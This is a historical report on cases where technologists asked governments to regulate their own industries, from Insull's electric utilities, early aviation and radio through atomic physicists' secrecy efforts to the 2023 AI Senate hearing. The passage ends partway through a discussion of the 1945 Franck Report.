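# When scientists and engineers ask governments to oversee their own technologies: precedents and motives

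## What does it mean for technologists to ask for oversight, and how unusual is it?

Since the 1890s, scientists, engineers and company founders have on several occasions asked governments to regulate the technologies they were building or selling. The electricity, aviation and radio industries did so in their early years, as did atomic physicists in the 1940s. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have done so since 2023, and their requests struck many listeners as new. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Richard Durbin, chair of the Judiciary Committee, told the witnesses that he could not recall people from large corporations coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". He said their message was "stop me before I innovate again", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).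 The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist, founder of AI companies and critic of current AI.

Durbin spoke only of what he could remember, but Axios wrote in *AI leaders* that this might be the first time the leaders of a technological revolution had all but begged for regulation.

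Two remarks made a century earlier by Herbert Hoover, US Secretary of Commerce from 1921 and later president, count against the claim. On 30 December 1921, he replied to a congressman who wanted a comment on regulation for a speech to the Aero Club. *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, by Downs, quotes him as calling aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Two months later he chaired a conference on radio in Washington, where everybody agreed that the air was "in a mess". Hoover said there that this was one of the few matters on which the country was "unanimous in its desire for more regulation", according to *Wanted*, a magazine article by Wilhelm (1922).

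The two remarks are also hard to reconcile, and the one about aviation was wrong when Hoover made it. Downs calls it "not quite accurately" put. The historian Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, calls it hyperbole. Lee says Hoover certainly knew of other industries that wanted regulation, and probably wrote his three-sentence reply quickly to enliven the congressman's speech. Hoover was right that aviation's supporters wanted a federal law. Claims of uniqueness seem to recur on this subject, though. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* describes a later aviation law as unique because the airlines had initiated it.

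Some narrower claims about 2023 are better supported. Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that OpenAI and IBM showed a willingness to work with regulators that "we don't usually see from tech companies", a claim limited to one sector in recent decades. Axios wrote that technology companies had asked for rules before, on privacy for example, but only after their products had caused a public outcry. Radio complicates even this narrower claim about timing. Broadcasting began shortly before Hoover took office, as Schwartz (2026) recounts in *Hoover and the Growth of Radio*, so the radio industry was asking for rules within a couple of years of its start. And when Durbin asked Montgomery what had changed in IBM's thinking, she replied that the company had called for AI regulation for years.

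Some historians would not be surprised by any of this. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, scholars inspired by Gabriel Kolko's work on the Populist and Progressive era came to see regulation as often, from the start, a tool of the industries it regulated. If they are right, industries have asked for regulation fairly regularly, and Durbin's surprise reflects the Washington he knew, where, he said, many senators had built careers on getting government out of the way.

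### What "regulation" can mean

People use the word "regulate" for very different arrangements. In this report, a technologist is a scientist, engineer, inventor or company founder who speaks publicly about a technology he or she helps to build. Oversight is a public body's legal power to inspect, restrict or stop an activity. The Los Angeles evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson was subject to it in the 1920s, when her radio station drifted across the wave band and interfered with other stations. In recollections that American Heritage reissued as *Radio Gets A Policeman* (2025), Hoover wrote that his department warned her repeatedly before a federal inspector sealed the station.

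Self-governance means rules that a profession or industry sets and enforces on itself, without legal compulsion. When Hoover asked the president of an association of radio amateurs how its members would keep order on their own wave band, the man answered that they would take an offender out and beat him up. Airlines also wanted to govern themselves. In 1929 they appointed eleven committees to study rates and other confused matters, and according to Time's *Aeronautics* (1929), the industry wanted to do any regulating of such matters itself.

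A moratorium halts certain work until its risks are better understood, and it can be voluntary or required by law. In the 1970s, the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources.

A license is permission that a person or firm must obtain from a public body before acting, and that the body can withdraw. Under the first federal aviation law, the government licensed pilots and issued airworthiness certificates for aircraft, as the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* explains. Registration is weaker, because it requires people only to tell a public body about an activity, not to get its consent. A scheme called licensing can be registration in practice. Under the Radio Act of 1912, a broadcaster needed a license, but the courts held that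 the Secretary of Commerce had no right to refuse one. Hazlett (1987), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, compares the result to free membership of a club with unlimited use of the band. So when someone proposes "licensing" AI, it matters whether the agency could refuse. Altman said at the hearing that an agency should clearly have the power to take licenses away.

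Requests for oversight also differ in which level of government would make the rules. Preemption is when a national law overrides state or local laws on the same matter. Around 1930 Clarence Young, the federal official in charge of aviation, complained that conflicting state and local laws were impeding the industry. New Jersey, for instance, had forbidden seaplanes to land on its inland lakes. According to Time's *Aeronautics* report, Young wanted the states to "relinquish all rights to regulate flying". Preemption can make rules simpler for an industry, but it can also cost towns rules they chose for themselves. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted rules for recombinant DNA laboratories that went beyond the federal requirements, and a preemptive national law could have overridden those rules.

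International control is oversight by a body with authority over national governments. Altman had something like this in mind when he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, as a precedent for AI. A treaty alone is not international control. In 1927, for example, delegates from 76 nations met in Washington to agree on the use of radio wave bands, but the resulting treaties were agreements among governments and placed no authority over them.

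Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Cable television would be an example, if the account by Hazlett, a critic of broadcast licensing, is right. Cable did not use the airwaves, so it could not interfere with anybody's signal, yet the Federal Communications Commission suppressed it through the 1960s and into the early 1970s. He says the commission targeted cable because it threatened the broadcasters.

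### Asking colleagues, asking for everyone, asking for someone else

Asking colleagues to hold back differs from asking a government for oversight, because colleagues cannot be compelled to comply. In spring 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged other physicists to stop publishing new findings on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that makes a bomb possible. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. He then proposed that journals register papers as they arrived and delay printing the dangerous ones, and some journals agreed. According to the essay *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had thinned out and took this as confirmation that a weapon was feasible.

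Altman's proposal was of a different kind, because he asked the state to bind everyone, including his own company. He suggested that the US government might combine licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a threshold of capability. But he also told the senators, as VentureBeat reported, that he did not intend the licensing scheme for what models could do at the time, so it would have applied to OpenAI and its rivals only later.

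Asking the state to regulate somebody else is much easier than asking it to regulate oneself. At the 1922 radio conference, a speaker named Klum told Hoover that he saw no saturation point for sales of receiving sets. He thought there should be some regulation of broadcasting stations, however, and possibly a limit on their number, since fifteen could probably cover the country (Radio Broadcast, 1922). That limit would have restricted broadcasters but not the sale of receivers. Others at the conference blamed the amateurs for the crowded air, and the amateurs' spokesman protested that they were being misrepresented. The "unanimous" desire for regulation that Hoover described was a real wish for order, but the people who shared it disagreed about who should give way.

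Many requests fall between these. In 2023 IBM urged Congress to regulate the use of AI in specific high-risk settings but not the technology itself. Such rules would bind IBM wherever it deployed AI in those settings, along with many firms that had never built a model. The early aviation industry welcomed federal licenses for its pilots but did not want federal control of its prices. At the 1929 airline conference, an operator named Halliburton proposed that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railroads, or a similar body draw up a schedule for the industry. William MacCracken, who was just retiring as the government's chief aviation official, spoke against government control of the business, pointing out that the railroads had run for 35 years before the government took control of them. Saying that an industry wants regulation therefore means little without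 specifying what the rules would cover and whom they would bind.

### Who is speaking, and from what motive

People who ask for oversight also differ in what they have at stake. A salaried scientist such as Berg doesn't profit from sales, so has little money to lose from a rule, but can lose research time, freedom to choose experiments and credit for being first. Such a scientist can gain if the field survives with a good reputation. Some speakers are both academics and entrepreneurs, such as Marcus, who testified as an emeritus professor and had also started companies.

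An inventor's interests are tied to a particular device. The Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) lists Edwin Armstrong, one of the inventors behind modern radio, among the invited members. Orderly airwaves would make radio inventions more useful, but a badly written rule could shut out a new one. Many inventors never ask for oversight. John Larson, who developed the polygraph in 1921 while both a physiology student and a police officer, was eager to use it on real crimes.

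Founders have their reputation, their control of a company and often a fortune at stake. They can also change what the company does without waiting for a law, which an outside scientist cannot do. A company that speaks through an officer, as IBM did through Montgomery, has customers to reassure and competitors to watch. It may already do much of what it recommends. IBM, for example, had an AI ethics board and was urging its peers to set up something similar. A rule requiring such a board would cost IBM less than it would cost a firm without one.

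Former employees have usually given up a salary and whatever influence they had inside the company, but they no longer have to defend an employer's product. Speaking out may put future jobs at risk or gain them an audience, and their inside knowledge goes out of date. The witnesses at a Senate hearing in September 2024 included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

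Any of these speakers might have one or more of the following motives:

- Fear of harm: Altman told the senators that his worst fear was that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world".
- Inability to slow down alone: a developer who would prefer to be more cautious may expect rivals to overtake it unless a law slows them too.
- Protection of research freedom: scientists may accept limits on some experiments in the hope of keeping politicians from banning the rest.
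- Public trust in a new market: the early airlines faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance, and Montgomery called trust IBM's "license to operate".
- Avoidance of harsher or inconsistent rules: Marcus observed that no company would want to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries.
- Advantage over competitors: some people in the AI industry told Axios in 2023 that they feared regulation would lock in the companies then in the lead.

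Several of these can be present at once, in one person or in an industry. Hoover remembered the radio world of 1922 as "anxious for regulation" because stations were ruining one another's signals. He also remembered that many of those broadcasters insisted their channels were private property, which he thought would have created a monopoly of enormous value.

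## Why did the electricity, aviation and radio industries ask to be regulated?

Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, asked for regulation before airlines or broadcasters existed. On 7 June 1898, in his presidential address to the National Electric Light Association, the trade body of American electric companies, he proposed that public bodies fix the prices his industry charged. In return, he wanted each company to have a territory to itself.

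At the time, an electric company needed a franchise, a city's permission to run wires along its streets. Cities often gave overlapping franchises to several companies so that competition would hold prices down (Geddes, *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*). In Chicago, about 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in 1907 (Bradley, *The Origins of Political Electricity*, 1996). Some people obtained franchises without meaning to supply anybody. Bradley cites a case in which promoters set up a dummy company to press Insull into buying it out.

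### Electricity: a territory in exchange for a price

Insull argued that competition between power companies "frightens the investor" and forces them to pay a very high price for capital. A power company has to spend heavily on generators and wires before it sells any electricity, so interest is a large part of its costs. If the city can license a rival at any time, lenders have to allow for a price war that leaves the company unable to repay them. Insull also thought the rivals would merge in the end anyway, leaving the merged company with duplicate equipment and the debts that had paid for it.

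An exclusive territory would remove that risk, so lenders would accept lower interest rates. But a company without rivals could overcharge. Insull therefore wanted public bodies to set all charges at cost "plus a reasonable profit", according to the extracts in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*. Since interest is part of cost, cheaper borrowing would then mean cheaper electricity. For example, a company that had borrowed $1 million would pay $80,000 a year in interest at 8 percent, but $50,000 at 5 percent. If the regulator allowed only costs and a fixed profit, customers would save the $30,000 difference.

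Insull also wanted to prevent municipal ownership, in which a city runs its own power plant. The number of municipal systems rose from 728 in 1900 to 1,534 in 1910, by Bradley's figures, though most were in small towns. Giberson recounts in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* that much of the 1898 speech compared private with public management, and that Insull asked whether city governments ran their existing affairs well enough to take on more. State price control would give voters who were angry about their bills an alternative to demanding a takeover. It would also move decisions from city to state government. Still, Insull said that if regulation failed, he would prefer municipal plants to competing franchises.

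Most of Insull's fellow executives disagreed with him in 1898. They found competition a burden, but they also saw a regulator with power over their rates and service as a threat. The spread of municipal plants changed their minds. In 1907 a committee of the association, led by Insull, warned that private companies could survive only if regulation replaced competition, and the members adopted its report as the lesser evil. The National Civic Federation, which brought together business, labor and academics, endorsed regulated monopoly the same year. John Commons, a University of Wisconsin economist who had worked with Insull on the federation's study, then drafted Wisconsin's law, and other states copied it. Bradley counts 33 states with commissions that had jurisdiction over electricity by 1915.

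Technology helped Insull's case. Alternating current could travel much farther than direct current, so one large plant could supply several towns. By 1917, a plant had to be big enough to serve about a third of an average state's population to produce electricity at the lowest cost, according to *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012). No single city could easily supervise a company of that size.

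### What Jarrell found, and the replies

The economist Gregg Jarrell found in a 1978 article, *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, that utilities charged lower prices in states where regulation came early, between 1912 and 1917, than in states where it came later. If states had adopted regulation to protect customers from monopolies, the states with the highest prices should have adopted it first. Jarrell counted regulation as effective three years after a state passed its law, so his figures for 1912 mostly describe the early group before its commissions had much effect. According to the passage Bradley quotes, utilities in the early group had 46 percent lower prices, 38 percent lower gross profits and 23 percent higher output that year than utilities in the later group. Geddes gives slightly different figures, corrected for differences in demand and cost: 45 percent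 lower prices, 30 percent lower profits and 25 percent higher output per head.

Jarrell estimated, as Geddes reports, that average prices rose by 25 percent and average profits by 40 percent once the commissions were at work. He concluded that utilities had become the main advocates of state regulation because competition was keeping their prices down.

The 25 percent figure may not mean that prices rose in the early states. Bradley quotes Jarrell as writing that prices there "had risen" by 1917, but Bradley also reports that the average national price fell by about a fifth, from 2.48 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917. Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell as finding that prices fell more slowly in the early states than elsewhere, which fits the national figures better. If they are right, customers in the early states missed out on part of a price cut.

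Later economists have offered a kinder explanation of the same pattern. A company cannot move a power plant, so a city can wait until the plant is finished and then cut the company's rates, or threaten to license a rival unless somebody pays a bribe. Economists call the earnings exposed in this way quasi-rents. On this explanation, the companies wanted protection from city politicians, and somewhat higher prices were needed to persuade anybody to invest. Lyon and Wilson summarize two studies that give this explanation some support. Knittel (2006) found that states with shortages of generating capacity tended to adopt regulation early. Neufeld (2008) found that states with a lot of capacity per head, whose companies had more to lose, also tended to adopt it early.

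In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, the blogger Michael Giberson likes Neufeld's explanation but asks why protection from corrupt cities had to come with a monopoly, since a state could presumably have protected several competing companies. He also asks what would stop the state from taking advantage of the companies as the cities had.

Higher prices are consistent with either explanation, so Lyon and Wilson looked at investment. A company that uses a monopoly to raise prices sells less electricity and needs fewer generators, whereas one that no longer fears city governments should build more. Using census data from 1902 to 1937, they found that the shift to state regulation was associated with a substantial decrease in private companies' propensity to invest, which supports Jarrell's explanation.

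Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used data on company bonds from 1910 to 1919 to test Insull's promise that state regulation would lower borrowing costs. They found that it did, but only slightly. They also found that utilities in regulated states produced more electricity than utilities in other states, which counts against the view that the companies simply restricted supply.

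It is still unclear how much customers lost, but there is better evidence on why the companies asked for regulation. They saved little on interest but gained a lot of protection from competitors, which was what Insull had wanted most. Bradley, a free-market advocate, also argues that if one company really could supply a city most cheaply, it could have beaten its rivals without a law. Insull would reply that customers pay for the wasted wires and plants while companies compete. McDonald (1958) defends Insull in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, crediting him with seeing that a monopoly needed public control, an idea that shocked his contemporaries.

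Insull had helped to create the state commissions, but he could not choose how later commissioners would use their powers, and regulation did not always suit him. In 1917, a year of wartime inflation, commissions around the country approved roughly 90 percent of applications to raise rates, which he noted with satisfaction. Two years later he declared that state regulation in Illinois was "at a crisis", because he feared that officials would cut rates for the sake of cutting them. He also wondered aloud whether regulation might "check enterprise".

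### Aviation: a license to reassure passengers and insurers

Unlike Insull, who had a profitable business when he asked for regulation, American airlines in the early 1920s had hardly any business to protect. Anybody could buy a surplus wartime aircraft and sell rides in it, and itinerant pilots called barnstormers did so at fairgrounds across the country. Their crashes frightened people away from flying in general. Careful operators had no good way to show the public or insurers that their pilots and aircraft were any better, so the new airlines had no liability insurance. Most states had not yet passed aviation laws, but as they did, a pilot who crossed several states in a day could expect different rules in each.

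A federal certificate would show passengers, insurers and investors that somebody independent had examined the pilot and the aircraft. Companies with commercial interests in air transport pressed the government for safety standards, arguing that unregulated flying would end in disaster, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. They also wanted the government to provide the lit airways, radio beacons and weather reports needed for flying at night or in cloud, which no small airline could pay for. According to the FAA's account of its own origins, the industry's leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. Accepting regulation was a condition of getting this help, but the regulation also helped the industry.

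By 1925 Congress had seen several aviation bills but had passed none that regulated civil flying. Downs blames "indifference, ego, suspicion, and ineptness". The manufacturers distrusted one another, and the groups that lobbied for aviation seldom agreed. Many politicians and members of the public suspected an "aviation trust", because investigators were still looking into the industry's dismal record of building aircraft during the First World War. The congressional committees that each handled part of aviation would not give up their share to a new committee. Hoover, aviation's chief ally in the government, mishandled the drafting of an important bill and offended congressmen whose support he needed.

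A military quarrel made things worse. General William "Billy" Mitchell, a war hero, wanted an air force independent of the army and navy. His allies in Congress wanted to combine military and civil aviation in a single department, so a bill about pilots' licenses could turn into an argument about national defense. In the autumn of 1925, a House committee under Florian Lampert seemed likely to recommend the single department. President Calvin Coolidge thought such a department unnecessary and expensive, and decided to act before the committee did.

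President Coolidge appointed a board under Dwight Morrow, a college friend and a partner at the bank J.P. Morgan. The other members included a pioneering aeronautical engineer, a judge, retired officers and members of Congress. Only one of the nine members was a Democrat, and nobody expected the board to propose anything radical. It heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, then advised against a single air department and recommended that the Commerce Department inspect aircraft and license pilots. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, the board published its report two weeks before the Lampert committee, which reached much the same findings. The Morrow Board separated civil flying from the dispute over the air force, which gave Congress a proposal it could pass.

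William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and wartime flying instructor who had helped found the National Aeronautic Association, supplied much of the language of the House bill. Advocates of states' rights still objected to federal power because the bill covered flights within a single state. Some congressmen feared that the Secretary of Commerce would become too powerful, while others worried about the cost of airports. A few argued that the bill took away landowners' rights to the air above their property. The final compromise limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying, but everybody who used the airways had to obey federal traffic rules. The states kept authority over flights within their borders but, according to Downs, never used it. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

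MacCracken became the first official in charge of carrying it out. His regulations of December 1926 required pilots, mechanics and aircraft in interstate commerce to have licenses, with a $500 fine for failing to apply.

American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. The industry had hoped for this growth, but licensing wasn't the only possible cause. Charles Lindbergh's flight from New York to Paris in May 1927 set off a craze for aviation, and better engines and aircraft came onto the market in the same years. The Post Office was also paying private companies to carry mail under a 1925 law. *Airlines and Air Mail* (van der Linden, 2002) argues that these contracts largely created the American airlines and that historians who concentrate on safety rules have missed this.

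Passenger numbers also don't measure safety. Measuring it would require comparing deaths per mile flown by the same kinds of operator before and after the Act, because total crashes could rise as the airline industry grew even if each flight became safer. This is hard to do fairly because no federal agency licensed civil pilots or investigated civil crashes before 1926, which makes the earlier records weak.

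There is still a fairly strong case for believing the aviation industry's stated motive. The operators were asking for inspections that they would have to pass themselves, and they stood to gain only if the public trusted those inspections. Smaller operators did later object to how the government awarded mail contracts. In 1930, after he had left office, MacCracken chaired meetings at which the Postmaster General and the large airlines discussed new mail routes, and most of the contracts went to three big companies. A Senate committee investigated the smaller operators' complaints, and the government cancelled all the mail contracts in 1934. The complaints were about which airlines the Post Office paid, and the licensing of pilots and aircraft continued.

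### Radio: too many stations, and too few channels

Broadcasters had a different problem, because one station could ruin another's service simply by transmitting. Eight American stations were on the air in 1920–21 and more than 500 by 1922 (Rosen, 1980, *The Modern Stentors*). Several parts of the government wanted control. The navy, which used radio to reach ships, would have been happy to see broadcasting banned, and the Post Office wanted a government monopoly of electrical communications. Hoover's Commerce Department was the most welcoming of the three to private broadcasters, which helps explain why they supported Hoover.

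The first radio conference, in February 1922, consisted mainly of officials, professors and engineers, and companies and other interested parties gave evidence. According to the Radio Service Bulletin, its members resolved that radio was a public utility and that the federal government should control it in the public interest. They asked Congress to give the Secretary of Commerce authority over setting up and operating stations. They also recommended that once the government had assigned all the frequencies in a region, it should license no more stations there until it had cause to revoke an existing license. This would have reduced interference and also protected those who already had stations.

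Westinghouse had a commercial reason to favor such a limit. Its representative, L. R. Klum, was the man who told Hoover that about fifteen stations could probably cover the country. Radio Broadcast (1922) reports that he openly said Westinghouse had gone into broadcasting to sell receiving sets. A few powerful stations with good programs would have given people a reason to buy them. Westinghouse had also started its own station, KDKA in Pittsburgh, in 1920, so it would have given up very little under the limit. Klum's worry about interference may still have been sincere.

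Hoover called a conference every year until 1925. At the fourth, in November of that year, he said that 578 stations were sharing 89 wavelengths and more than 175 license applications were pending. Stations had also become more powerful, and powerful stations have to be farther apart to share a wavelength. The total power of stations of 500 watts or more had risen from 67,500 to 236,500 watts in a year. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) record his warning that "we have no more channels".

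He rejected the obvious remedies, which were to make stations share their hours and to widen the band of wavelengths open to broadcasting. He argued that sharing hours would ruin the best stations, because a good station now cost more than $150,000 to build, and running it one day a week cost almost as much as running it all seven. He thought six full-time stations would serve a city better than eighteen that each had a third of the time. He opposed widening the band because most people's sets could not receive the extra channels and amateurs were using those channels. These were reasonable points about the equipment of 1925, and they also suited the owners of expensive stations that were already on the air.

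The largest radio companies supported Hoover in public but did not want a law right away. Rosen writes that AT&T, General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America wanted regulation only after the industry had become economically and organizationally stable. Their insistence on waiting helped delay legislation for more than six years. Meanwhile they were fighting one another for control of the business. They settled in 1926, when AT&T withdrew from broadcasting and the others formed the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) to run a national network. The companies presumably delayed the regulation they had asked for to make sure it would preserve an arrangement they liked.

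### How Hoover lost his powers

Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had been assigning wavelengths and hours to radio stations without clear authority under the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress had passed with telegraphy from ships in mind. In 1923, in a case brought by the Intercity Radio Company, a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not allow him to refuse a license, although he could choose a wavelength that would cause the least interference. Stations mostly followed his assignments after that, because otherwise they would have interfered with one another more.

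Eugene McDonald, who was president of the radio manufacturer Zenith and had served on the 1925 conference's committee on legislation, then decided to break the rules. Hoover's department had restricted Zenith's Chicago station to two hours a week, and soon after the conference McDonald moved it without permission to a channel that the United States had left to Canada. The government prosecuted, but in April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled for Zenith because the judge found nothing in the 1912 Act that allowed the Secretary to restrict a station in this way. In July the acting attorney general advised Hoover that he had no power to assign wavelengths or to limit stations' power and hours. Hoover stopped trying to do so, and over the following months stations changed channels and raised their power as they pleased. Rosen thinks McDonald planned his defiance to make Congress act.

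Congress granted the radio industry's request for regulation within a year, passing the Radio Act in February 1927. The act did not put Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover in charge, as he had wanted. Many senators expected him to run for president in 1928 and did not want him to control the airwaves, so Congress created an independent Federal Radio Commission instead. License applicants had to show that they would serve the public interest and had to give up any claim to own their channels.

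In August 1928 the commission announced General Order 40, a plan for the broadcast band that took effect that November. It reserved 40 of the 90 channels available to American stations as "clear channels", each used at night by a single powerful station that could reach a large area. Other stations had to share the remaining channels, and many lost their evening hours or had to cut their power. The plan favored well-equipped commercial stations, including many that belonged to the networks. Colleges and other non-commercial broadcasters did badly because they often could not afford the equipment or lawyers they needed to keep a good channel. WCFL, the station of the Chicago Federation of Labor, lost its evening hours, when most of its working-class audience could listen.

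### Could the courts have done it?

The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks a commission was unnecessary. He argues that before 1926 broadcasters generally respected a rule of first come, first served, and people bought and sold stations together with their wavelengths. In his account, the confusion began only when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the assignments. Courts were already starting to settle disputes over wavelengths. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, sued the Oak Leaves station for moving too close to its wavelength, and in November 1926 an Illinois court sided with the Tribune. The judge reasoned that WGN had spent money and built up an audience on that channel, and had gained a right to it by using it first.

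On Hazlett's account, this was the beginning of usable property rights in the airwaves. Stations could have sued over interference, and newcomers could have bought channels from existing holders. Congress cut this short by requiring broadcasters to sign away any claim of ownership. Hazlett thinks this suited established stations, which got protection from new competitors, and politicians, who kept some influence over broadcasters because licenses could expire.

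Hoover had already offered an answer to this at the 1925 conference, where he said that public ownership of the channels had prevented "private monopolies". He compared radio channels to navigation channels, which nobody expects a shipping company to own. A first-come rule would have given whoever happened to build a transmitter in the early 1920s permanent control of a scarce means of speaking to the public. Leaving the matter to the courts also posed a practical difficulty. The Oak Leaves ruling came from a single state court and concerned two stations near the same city, but powerful stations interfered with one another across state lines. It isn't clear how quickly judges in different states would have arrived at compatible rules for several hundred stations.

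Hoover's answer is better as an argument against giving channels away permanently than as a defense of what the commission did. The government could have auctioned or leased the channels for fixed periods, without granting them forever or having officials judge who deserved to broadcast. The 1928 plan also didn't prevent concentration of control, since it strengthened the large commercial stations and the networks. But Hazlett's alternative had only a few months to develop before Congress ended it, so nobody can be sure it would have worked. Still, the Illinois ruling undermines the claim that federal licensing was the only way to stop stations from interfering with one another.

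The aviation industry asked for regulation mainly because of the danger to the public, although it also hoped that safer flying would bring it customers, insurance and investment. Insull asked for regulation of prices and territories to bring order to the electricity market, not to address the danger of overhead wires, whose multiplication a writer in 1889 had called a "crying evil and danger". The broadcasters also wanted mainly order, and complained that interference kept listeners from hearing their programs. Interference with ships' distress calls could be fatal, which is partly why the navy cared so much about radio, but by 1925 those calls had their own wavelength.

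## What did the atomic scientists ask governments to do, and what came of it?

The physicists who first worried about atomic weapons were not trying to bring order to a market or reassure customers. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who reached England in 1933 after fleeing the Nazis, was trying to control an atomic explosive years before anybody knew how to make one. He had realized that if a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those two could break up two more nuclei, and so on, in a chain reaction that would release enormous energy.

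Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. A patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict what others did with his work, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). In 1935 Szilard also suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about both measures. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he had in mind at the time, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

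In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Germany. Szilard, by then in New York, told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that work on fission should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, so he thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

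By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi still believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he went along with the majority and asked the Physical Review to hold the group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris that papers be dated but not printed, and that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchange results in manuscript. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it would work. The organizers still needed Joliot's agreement.

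Joliot refused. His group wanted credit, but they also had better reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everybody would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken American news release had led them to think that the main discovery was already public.

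On 22 April 1939 Nature published the French group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. One British physicist decided to warn his government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office.

### The government declines, and the physicists do it themselves

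Szilard next turned to the US government. With Albert Einstein's help, he had prompted President Franklin Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, and he hoped it would organize secrecy as well as research. He suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the publications they would lose. He got his only response in April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

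American physicists began restricting what they published on fission in the summer of 1940. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, an element that turns into plutonium, without seeing what it meant for bombs. Other physicists, including some in Britain, protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, used his position to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. As France was falling to the German army, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

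This self-governance probably did some good. Fermi's planned reactor needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and he had found that carbon absorbs almost none. A senior colleague persuaded him, against his principles, to keep the result to himself. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

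But the silence in the journals also alerted Soviet physicists. Georgy Flerov, who had worked on fission before the war, wrote to Joseph Stalin in April 1942 to plead for a Soviet uranium project. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports that Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, thought the letter might have played some role. Stalin also had a warning from Soviet spies, who had obtained a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Stalin might well have started the project without Flerov's letter.

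### The Franck Report

From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build the bomb. Its University of Chicago laboratory, known as the Met Lab, had solved most of its problems by 1944, and its scientists began discussing what would happen after the war. Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to prepare for international control by sharing nuclear technology with other nations, including the Soviet Union. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Roosevelt listened sympathetically but Churchill angrily rejected the idea. In spring 1945 Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be President Harry Truman's secretary of state. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

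On 11 June 1945 seven Met Lab scientists, chaired by the German refugee physicist James Franck, completed a report for the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by rejecting, one by one, the ways the United States might protect itself without an international agreement.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy would not last, because scientists in Britain, France, Germany and Russia already understood the basic physics. The United States and its friends could not buy up all the uranium, because Czechoslovakia had some and the Soviet Union, being so large, almost certainly did too. Having more bombs would not be enough, because an enemy who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together. The only real protection the report identified was to scatter the country's industry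 and city populations. It estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, so no area of that size could hold a large share of the country's industry or people. It called the difficulties of scattering them "staggering", and raised the idea mainly to show what the country would face without an agreement.

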